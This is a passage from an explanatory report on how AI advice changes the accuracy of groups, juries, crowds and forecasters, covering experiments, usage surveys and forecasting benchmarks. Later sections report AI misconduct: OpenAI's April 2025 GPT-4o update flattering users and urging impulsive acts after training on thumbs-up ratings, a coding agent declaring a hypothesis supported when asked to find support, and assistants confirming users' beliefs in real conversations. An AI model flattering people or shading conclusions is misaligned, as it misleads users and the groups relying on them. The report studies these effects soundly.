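Trainees in the second experiment still benefited from the AI after they lost access to it. Some had it for only the first 15 scans. On the remaining scans they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had it, and their simulated committees were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 82.1%. This is the opposite of the skill loss that some models of AI adoption assume. He and colleagues suggest that the lasting benefit depended on the scan staying in view and on prizes for the most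 accurate trainees, which gave people a reason to compare the AI's reading with their own.

### When advice removes errors and when it adds them

For a majority vote, what matters is whether the AI is right on the questions where most people are wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most people right alone | The majority stays right | Advice can add a machine error |
| Most people wrong alone | Advice can remove a human error | The majority stays wrong |

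Advice improves a group's accuracy if it flips more answers in the lower left cell than in the upper right. The trainees shared many false alarms, so the AI had many errors to correct. The unaided groups in the image study were already accurate, so the AI had fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to overturn. A group can check for this in advance by answering some questions without AI and comparing its answers with the known ones. If voting is barely more accurate than the average member, people are probably making the same mistakes, and an outside source with different weaknesses could help.

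Group accuracy also depends on how often members copy wrong advice. Trainees who had the AI's help during diagnosis agreed with it 77% of the time when it was right, but only 33% of the time when it misread a scan. On average, a majority vote in a large group of them would therefore still have rejected its errors. If they had followed wrong answers as often as people do in some chatbot experiments, the majority would have voted for the AI's answer on the five scans it misread.

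Neither study settles how uneven uptake affects group accuracy. He et al. drew each committee from a single condition, so their results compare committees in which everyone had the AI with committees in which nobody did.

### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

Some groups could avoid the problem by never showing members the AI's answer. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI decide a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

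In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Explaining the AI's advice did not usually close the gap. The tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice and worse in three. Those three all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

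The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

| When a person and the AI disagreed | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person seeing the advice ends up right | 34% | 80% |
| Second person, judging separately, is right | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second person judged the case afresh, which helped when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the second person was right slightly less than half the time, even though the first person had got these cases right. As in the age-guessing experiment, the questions the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

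Berger and colleagues explain the weakness of advice with signal detection theory, originally a way of describing how well someone tells a signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The hit rate is how often people adopt correct advice that contradicts them, and the false alarm rate is how often they adopt wrong advice that contradicts them. Two numbers summarise these rates:

discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

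response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discrimination measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and a positive response bias means they are generally reluctant to follow advice. The averages in the table give a hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so discrimination is about 0.4, which is poor, and response bias is about 0.6, which indicates reluctance to follow both good and bad advice.

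Suppose people alone are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors. At the hit and false alarm rates above, advised people would be right 75% of the time and the tree 83%. To match the tree, advised people would need a hit rate of 64% without more false alarms. Copying the AI every time would make them right 80% of the time.

Across the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, discrimination and response bias did not differ systematically between strong and weak performers. The weakest third had the most to gain from good advice but did not take more of it. The tree outperformed advice by 8 points when the first person came from this third, and by 1.9 points when that person came from the strongest third.

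A tree needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so it takes more human effort than advice. But in an earlier analysis of six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a three-person majority vote and was up to 10 points more accurate. An AI can improve on a third human vote even if it is somewhat less accurate than the people, because people's errors tend to resemble other people's more than a machine's.

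All of this depends on members not having consulted the AI already. If members working alone are right 70% of the time, the tree corrects 49% of the AI's errors, because both people must reject the wrong answer. If 40% of members privately copy the same AI first, each member is right only 42% of the time on questions the AI gets wrong, and the tree corrects about 18% of its errors. Private use of an assistant could therefore seriously weaken a procedure that appears to keep judgments independent.

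### Crowds of people and language models

An AI can also join a crowd as a voting member. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) combined people's ratings with those of 18 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The task was to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping the group they described, such as men for women.

The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%. The models' mistakes were also much more alike than people's. Abels and Lenaerts measured this similarity with the Q-statistic, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and approaches 1 when they fail on the same questions. It averaged 0.39 between people and 0.86 between models. Choosing several assistants instead of one would therefore have added less independence than one would expect from their number.

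| Groups of eight | Correct with a simple average | Correct with weights that vary by topic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Highest-scoring models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and highest-scoring models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

The weights in the last column come from a method that learns who is reliable on headlines about age, ethnicity or gender. With a simple average, crowds that mixed people with randomly chosen models performed between people alone and models alone, while crowds that mixed people with the best models outperformed both. With learned weights, mixed crowds performed best whether they included randomly chosen models or the best ones.

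A model in such a crowd is like a member who copies an assistant's answer unchanged. The mixed crowd therefore resembles a group with extremely uneven uptake, where some members copy the AI's answer and others never ask for it. On this task, the group did better when it kept some non-users than when it replaced them with more copies of good but similar advice.

Simple averaging did little to reduce errors that people and models shared. Both rated good news about white people as more believable than good news about Black people. On genuine headlines, the gap was 0.17 for groups of people, 0.24 for groups of models and 0.21 for mixed groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The learned weights reduced it to 0.05 in mixed groups. But learning the weights requires past questions with known answers, which juries and housing cooperatives seldom have.

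### Panels of several AIs

When one person consults several AIs, their agreement can mislead her. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people in Japan predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether speed daters wanted to meet again, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three AIs made people more accurate than one on the income and dating tasks, and five brought no further benefit.

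In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when two were wrong and one dissented. The corresponding rates were 42% and 75% in the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% in the dating task. But people also adopted correct advice less often when the panel was split.

At these rates, if all members of a large electorate consulted the same panel and behaved like the average participant, a unanimous wrong panel would lead the majority to the wrong answer in every task, even if every voter had been right beforehand. With one dissenter on the panel, the majority would still choose the right answer if its initial support was above 83% in the income task, 77% in the dating task or 67% in the reoffending task.

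More disagreement among the AIs did not always help. When five AIs split four to one, people were still more accurate than before they saw the advice, but when the AIs split three to two, accuracy did not reliably improve in any task. Some participants said disagreement confused them.

In this experiment, the researchers drew a separate panel of AIs for each participant, so the questions on which the whole panel gave the same wrong answer differed from person to person. Real users who all consult the same three popular assistants would get unanimous wrong answers on the same questions.

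### What happens at partial adoption

In most groups, some members use AI and others don't. Experiments that compare no AI with AI for everyone leave out this situation, but three studies from 2026 examine levels of use between those extremes. They test the assumption that the effects of AI grow steadily as more people use it, though none measures whether a group gets factual questions right.

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied live groups in which some members were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, participants were paired at random, described the same abstract shape, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Groups gradually settled on a common way of describing the shape.

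| AI agents in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

A few agents helped people agree, probably because the agents adapted to them. When agents made up a third or half of the group, people and agents favored different descriptions, and agreement fell. It recovered when agents made up three-quarters of the group, but people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. In groups with few agents, most descriptions compared the shape to something real, such as a sitting rabbit. With 75% agents, almost none did, and both people and agents listed triangles and squares.

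The agents had an advantage because they started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Chen and colleagues tested this by instructing agents to hold on to their wording more firmly in groups that were one-third agents. Agreement fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording, more than doubled. Using a weaker AI model for the same share of members left agreement at 0.73, so the drop at one-third does not depend on group composition alone.

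High agreement would be a poor sign of accuracy in such a group. The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents agreed about equally well, and whose view had prevailed was clear only from the content of what they agreed on. For a factual question, the disagreement in groups with shares of agents between these two might even be useful if the group then voted, because members would not all have adopted one answer.

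Creative work gives another view of partial adoption. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected short stories and scientific hypotheses from people working alone and with AI. They then mixed the two sets in different proportions. If a share x of people use AI, the average difference between two randomly chosen answers is

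(1 − x)² × D_H + x² × D_A + 2x(1 − x) × D_HA

D_H is the average difference between two answers written without AI, D_A is the average between two written with AI, and D_HA is the average between one of each. The formula follows from the three kinds of pair a random draw can produce. If the AI gives everyone much the same idea, D_A is small and diversity falls as adoption rises. If D_HA is larger than both D_H and D_A, diversity peaks at partial adoption, because the group then contains two different kinds of answer. For example, if D_H is 0.6, D_A is 0.5 and D_HA is 0.7, diversity is 0.6 when nobody uses AI, 0.625 when half do and 0.5 when everyone does.

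With a single AI model, diversity generally fell as adoption rose, most steeply when people copied the AI's text. It fell much less when people wrote the final version themselves from the AI's ideas, and for hypotheses it ended slightly above the level without AI. Using five models with varied personas also helped, and several of those curves peaked at partial adoption. But Nguyen and colleagues calculated the values for partial adoption from answers collected separately. The result might have been different if non-users had read what users wrote, as they would in most real groups.

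The cost of sounding alike may also rise fastest at the start. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, model a writer whose idea loses value when others produce similar ones. The expected loss is

value of being distinctive × (1 − e^(−XΔ))

where X is the number of other people using the same AI and Δ is how much more its outputs resemble one another than unaided people's do. If Δ is 0.05, ten other users take away 39% of the value of being distinctive and fifty take away 92%, so the next fifty hardly matter. The shape of this curve is an assumption. The measured part is Δ, which was positive for all three language models they tested on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. Giving the models varied personas reduced it.

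### Many analysts, one coding agent

Researchers who analyse the same data also form a crowd, and their field can draw on the spread of their results. In an earlier project, 73 teams used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each one 20 times.

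The agents used a range of methods. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. Their estimates mostly resembled the humans'. The one hint of a shared error was that both agents departed from the human teams in the same direction when building an overall index of support for social policy.

The conclusions were easier to change. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. The agent's estimates barely changed, but it had mostly dropped the rule for deciding what they implied.

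The effect on a research field would depend on how the field combines teams' results. If many teams used the agent and some asked it to find support, the average of their estimates would barely change, but a count of their conclusions could change completely. Uneven instructions would matter more than uneven use, because teams with the same tool could reach opposite conclusions from similar numbers.

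### Varying who adopts

In the averaging model, a group's error depends on whether the people who would err most rely most on the assistant. A direct test would change who uses the AI while holding average uptake fixed. None of the experiments and simulations above does this and measures the group's accuracy. He and colleagues changed whether everyone had help, Chen and colleagues changed how many agents took part, and Nguyen and colleagues changed the share of users and measured diversity.

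*Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) is the nearest test, though it used decision aids such as a piece of information or a rule of thumb, not AI assistants. Some people chose among the aids before making an estimate, while others received them at random. In one experiment, 947 participants predicted the latest American inflation figure before its release, and in the other, 1,198 estimated the number of sweets in a bowl.

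Both crowds were more accurate when members chose their own aids, an effect Atwell and Twyman call "metawisdom". It arose because people picked different aids and so made different errors, which offset one another, not because most people picked the best aid.

This gives some reason to think that self-chosen, uneven use can limit errors. But choice can change both how many people use each aid and who uses it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who uses it. The participants also had several aids to choose from, whereas someone deciding whether to ask a popular assistant often has only that assistant and her own judgment. If she and her neighbours all ask it, there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel out.

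A direct test would not be hard to design. Experimenters could record a hundred people's unaided answers, then give the same assistant to the weakest forty, the strongest forty or a random forty, and have the group vote on some questions the assistant gets right and some it gets wrong. They could also spread forty users evenly over ten committees or concentrate them in four.

Researchers could do part of this without new participants by using the five datasets in which Berger and colleagues compared skill levels. These datasets contain answers from the same people with and without advice. Researchers could rank people on half of the cases and use the other half to simulate groups in which only the weak or only the strong members had seen the AI's answer. They could not learn from these data who would have asked for the advice, because the experimenters showed it to everyone.

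## Evidence from real use: surveys, usage records, forecasts and a faulty update

Researchers decide who sees an AI's advice in an experiment, but in everyday use people choose for themselves whether to seek it. Surveys and usage records give some idea of how much those choices vary between people. They are good evidence of who asks an assistant for advice, but much weaker evidence of how much its answers change anyone's decisions.

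### Who uses chatbots

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. Chatbot use varied most by age, according to the Pew Research Center's tables from the survey.

| | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use one daily | 24% | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
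| Ask for medical advice | 20% | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Ask for emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Read AI summaries in search results | 60% | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

The age gap depends on what people ask about. Among chatbot users, roughly 48% of those aged 65 and over ask for medical advice, compared with 41% of those under 30, so older users seem just as willing as younger ones to ask about their health. For emotional support, the figures are about 9% and 30%.

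Men and women are now about equally likely to use a chatbot (50% and 47%), whereas men were 11 points ahead in 2024. But 27% of men use one daily, compared with 20% of women. Use rises with family income, from 41% in the lowest of three tiers to 66% in the highest. Gottfried and colleagues do not report use by education, and income is only a rough substitute for it. Asian Americans are the most likely to use a chatbot, at 70%, compared with between 46% and 49% for white, Hispanic and Black Americans.

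Republicans and Democrats use chatbots at almost the same rate (49% and 50%). If all chatbot users shared one politically slanted assistant, it could therefore influence about as many people in each party.

Attitudes to AI do not predict these patterns well. Adults under 30 use chatbots most, but 48% of them expect AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over.

The age gap is large enough to affect the outcome in the majority-voting model. Shaw and Nave's participants, who had a chat window beside every puzzle, asked for and followed the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time. If all chatbot users did this at the same rate before a vote, about 28% of people under 30 would copy a wrong answer, compared with about 10% of people aged 65 and over. If a large student union and a large pensioners' association each voted on a hard question that 60% of their independent voters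 get right, the students would get it wrong and the pensioners would get it right, because the wrong answer wins once 17% of voters copy it.

These copying rates are probably too high, since many chatbot users would not consult one before a vote. They also don't distinguish frequent users from occasional ones, although fewer than half of users under 30 open a chatbot every day. Survey figures on use can therefore help identify where a shared error might do harm, but they don't measure reliance, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may still do what she had planned.

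### People who never open a chatbot

Half of American adults don't use chatbots. Among them, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% concern about their personal information, 45% distrust of the chatbots' accuracy, and 29% not knowing how to use them. About two-thirds of these nonusers said they were unlikely to start within a year. Those who said "not at all likely" make up roughly a fifth of all adults.

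Most large groups will therefore probably still have some members who judge without a chatbot for a while, although their number is falling. In August 2024, only 33% of adults said they had ever used a chatbot, though the question was slightly different then. Whether the remaining non-users help a group depends on how well they judge alone, which the survey did not test. Someone who avoids chatbots to protect their privacy may know a lot or very little about the question the group is deciding.

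Some people who don't use chatbots still get AI answers from the summaries at the top of search results. More adults read these summaries than use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read them without using a chatbot. Among people aged 50 to 64, the figure is at least 17%. Another 10% of adults weren't sure whether they had read one.

AI summaries make exposure to AI more even across age groups. Adults under 30 are almost three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use a chatbot, but less than twice as likely to read summaries. The survey has no data on how much weight readers give a summary they did not ask for.

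### Countries and experienced users

Anthropic (2026) studied conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in February 2026. The 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45% in its previous report. Use became more even within the United States, where the share of the ten heaviest-using states fell from 40% to 38%. Anthropic estimates that states could reach roughly equal use in five to nine years.

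Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* adds that adoption of Claude in Washington, D.C. is four times what the city's size would suggest. Many of the people who draft federal policy work there, and in the voting model, such clustering can let an assistant's error control some committees while leaving others untouched. However, only 6% of American adults use Claude, and ChatGPT use could be distributed quite differently geographically.

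Anthropic also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was about 3 points when comparing conversations about the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the purpose and the user's country. Experienced users were also more likely to refine an answer over several messages and less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction.

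Longer-term users may have learned to use the assistant better, but Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been more technical from the start and that people who got poor results may have left. Suppose half of all new users explain their problems well and succeed 80% of the time, the other half succeed 60% of the time, and nobody improves. If 90% of the first half and 50% of the second are still using the assistant after six months, the remaining users succeed about 73% of the time, compared with 70% for newcomers. This 3-point gap arises without any learning, and comparing people within the same task and country would not remove it.

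If experience brings better answers, an assistant's mistakes affect newcomers more than regular users. But Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and a model that misses its own mistake during a conversation may miss it again when grading. These figures therefore can't show whether experienced users are better at catching errors. Axios describes the gap as a skills gap hardening into a class gap, but a difference of a few points on this measure is weak evidence for that.

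### Several chatbots with similar errors

Most chatbot users use ChatGPT. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults used it, or about nine in ten chatbot users. 24% of adults used Google's Gemini, 17% used Microsoft's Copilot and 14% used Meta AI. Adding up the shares for all seven chatbots in the survey gives an average of about 2.4 chatbots per user, so many people could check one chatbot's answer against another's.

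Such a check works only if the chatbots make different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested this on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, whose answers were already known. Spiro asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" and measured each error as that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. At that level, averaging all three reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts would (Spiro puts the figure at 1.3).

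Some models may have seen the outcomes of older questions during training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right, and found a correlation of 0.78.

Part of the correlation comes from the way Spiro measured error, because the same outcome enters every model's error on a question. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, and each gives a probability of heads near 50%, varying randomly by about 10 points. Both are about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors correlate at about 0.96, although they share no bias and neither has influenced the other.

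A high correlation means that consulting a second model adds little, but it can arise because the models lack the same information, not only because they share a bias. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same questions. Abels and Lenaerts did this with news headlines and also found that models' mistakes were much more alike than people's.

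All three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Looking for the errors in a real crowd

Spiro then looked for signs that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after the start of February 2023. A community forecast is a median weighted toward recent forecasts.

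If a community forecast moves towards a model's answer, the crowd may have copied the model, or both may simply be right. Spiro separated these possibilities with a regression:

change in forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The second coefficient, β₂, resembles the crowd's average weight on advice. The estimate was 0.023, as if the community had moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%). Spiro found no detectable effect, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting a true effect as small as the estimate, so the result is weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect.

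The test is better evidence against a large effect. Logg's participants moved 30% to 45% of the way towards advice, which is far above the top of the interval. But the test covers only about the first two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have had time to form a habit of asking it. It also represents AI advice with forecasts from models that Spiro queried in 2025, rather than from the version of ChatGPT that people could use at the time.

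Metaculus forecasters also had good reason to ignore these models. The community's average squared error across all the questions was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. A less expert crowd might have given the models more weight.

Spiro suggests that a median may hide the influence of a few people who copy AI. This is true when the advice is wildly wrong, but in the earlier model of medians, a modest error moved the median more than the mean. With only a few people copying, either shift would be hard to detect in practice.

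In a third analysis, Spiro compared the topics on which people and models were most biased. Before ChatGPT launched, their biases were similar across five topics, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 points. On questions that resolved after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what we would expect if people had begun copying the models.

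With only five topics and 60 later questions, the change could easily be due to chance, and the earlier similarity was only borderline significant. Spiro thinks models learned human biases from their training data. If so, an assistant would tend to confirm mistakes that people already make, and group members who never consult it would be a weak safeguard on those questions.

### When bots match professional forecasters

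AI forecasting has improved a great deal since Spiro's study. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems that research and answer questions on their own. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a summer score of −0.26, a difference between the teams that chance could easily produce.

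Other comparisons gave similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with people.

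Copying a forecast from one of the best bots would therefore now make most people more accurate. These bots are no longer worse than the crowd, but a crowd that copies one loses the benefit of combining its own judgment with the bot's.

Suppose a large crowd's average forecast and a bot's forecast each typically miss by 10 points. If everyone copies the bot, the crowd's average still misses by 10. If half copy it and half forecast alone, and the bot's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the average typically misses by only about 7, which is better than if everyone or no one copied the bot. But if the bot's errors correlate with the crowd's at 0.8, the average misses by about 9.5, so keeping half the crowd independent improves accuracy very little.

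The value of the non-users therefore depends on how similar the bot's errors are to theirs, which can't be determined from the Metaculus scores. Two teams can score equally well by making the same forecasts or by being right on different questions. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams clearly weren't interchangeable.

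Few people who ask a chatbot for a forecast are using a system like the winning bots. The winner of the spring tournament ran several research processes in parallel and combined repeated forecasts from different models. None of Metaculus's own simpler bots, which give one model a standard prompt and a news summary, reached the top ten. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so a group that relied on an average bot would still have lost accuracy.

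The influence of bots also becomes harder to trace as they improve. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots because the bots might otherwise have copied them. When a crowd and a bot can see each other's answers and they agree, either may have influenced the other.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a faulty update to ChatGPT reached a very large number of people at once. OpenAI had changed GPT-4o, then the default model, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. Its responses flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

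OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers using several reward signals and adjusts the model to give more high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

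None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI followed the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that users of the free version got the old model back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

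User complaints seem to have contributed to the update's withdrawal. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery beforehand, along with growing concern among AI experts and former executives. OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up and included user feedback among the signals it watched that weekend. It did not explain how much the complaints mattered compared with its own checks, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have acted as quickly without them.

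Differences between users may have helped here in a way that the voting models leave out. A few people who notice an assistant's error and complain can expose it, even though outvoting it would take a majority. If one weekly user in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. The average reaction did not reveal the problem, since users in the earlier trial had liked the update on the whole.

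The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because the model praised almost any idea. When a writing assistant subtly favours one side of a political issue, the bias is much harder to notice and so to complain about. Most participants in the experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues never noticed it.

Because so many people used one assistant, the fault spread within a day or so, but a single company could also withdraw the update for everyone. The same fault in a hundred separately run assistants would have needed a separate repair in each. The withdrawal could not undo what people had already done on the assistant's advice, and OpenAI's accounts of the incident contain no estimate of how many decisions the update affected.

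### Conversations in which users give up their own judgment

Users' ratings helped cause the GPT-4o fault, and a much larger study of real conversations suggests why such ratings are a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to look for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential" because transcripts rarely show whether harm followed.

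According to Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, between one in 50 and one in 70 for each kind.

The rates varied by topic. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on healthcare or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development. Rates were higher among users who seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority.

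In the most common pattern, the assistant confirmed what the user already believed. Users often asked for such answers and seldom questioned them. For example, some asked what to write to a partner, sent the assistant's text almost word for word and came back for the next message. Some of them later regretted it and wrote that the message had not sounded like them.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% that they had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because people may never return to the chat to describe what happened next. But even a few false alarms can inflate the rate of such a rare pattern. If the AI classifier wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted belief. Sharma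 and colleagues report that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

For group decisions, it matters whether the same few people account for most of these conversations. One severe conversation in 1,300 could mean that one user in 1,300 has only severe conversations, in which case most groups would have no affected member. It could also mean that everyone has one occasionally, so that any member might be affected on a given question. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they couldn't tell these possibilities apart.

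The findings on users' ratings are the most relevant to the GPT-4o episode. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but users who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still approved. A company may therefore learn about bad personal advice from users who regret following it, but receive few complaints about convincing factual errors because users remain satisfied.

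People who rate conversations are not typical users, so these comparisons may not hold for everyone. The same limitation applies to the rise in moderate and severe cases in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. Cases may have risen because the assistant changed, because people became more willing to discuss personal matters with it, or because different people started leaving ratings.

Most of the distortions concerned private matters, such as what another person was thinking, and would seldom affect a vote. The topic of society and culture is the exception that deserves attention, because it had the highest rate of apparent actual harm of any topic in Anthropic's summary, at about 0.65% of conversations.

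### Tracing advice to a decision

No available record connects what an assistant told people with what their group then decided. AI companies have the conversations but no record of the votes or budgets that followed, and Metaculus lacks the conversations behind its forecasts. A forecasting site could collect some of the missing data by asking its members to record whether they had consulted an AI and what it had answered. Spiro estimates that about 500 questions spanning the launch of ChatGPT would be enough to detect an effect as small as the one in the study, and suggests repeating the test on sites whose users are less expert.

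Researchers could also study the GPT-4o update, because its dates are known. They could compare decisions from those five days with decisions from the weeks before and after, in groups that used ChatGPT heavily and groups that hardly used it. They would have to check whether members became more extreme or more certain, since sycophancy pushes people in different directions and might not change the group's average. Five days may also be too short to yield enough decisions. An update that slanted advice in one direction would be easier to detect in the averages, but researchers would first have to learn that it had happened.
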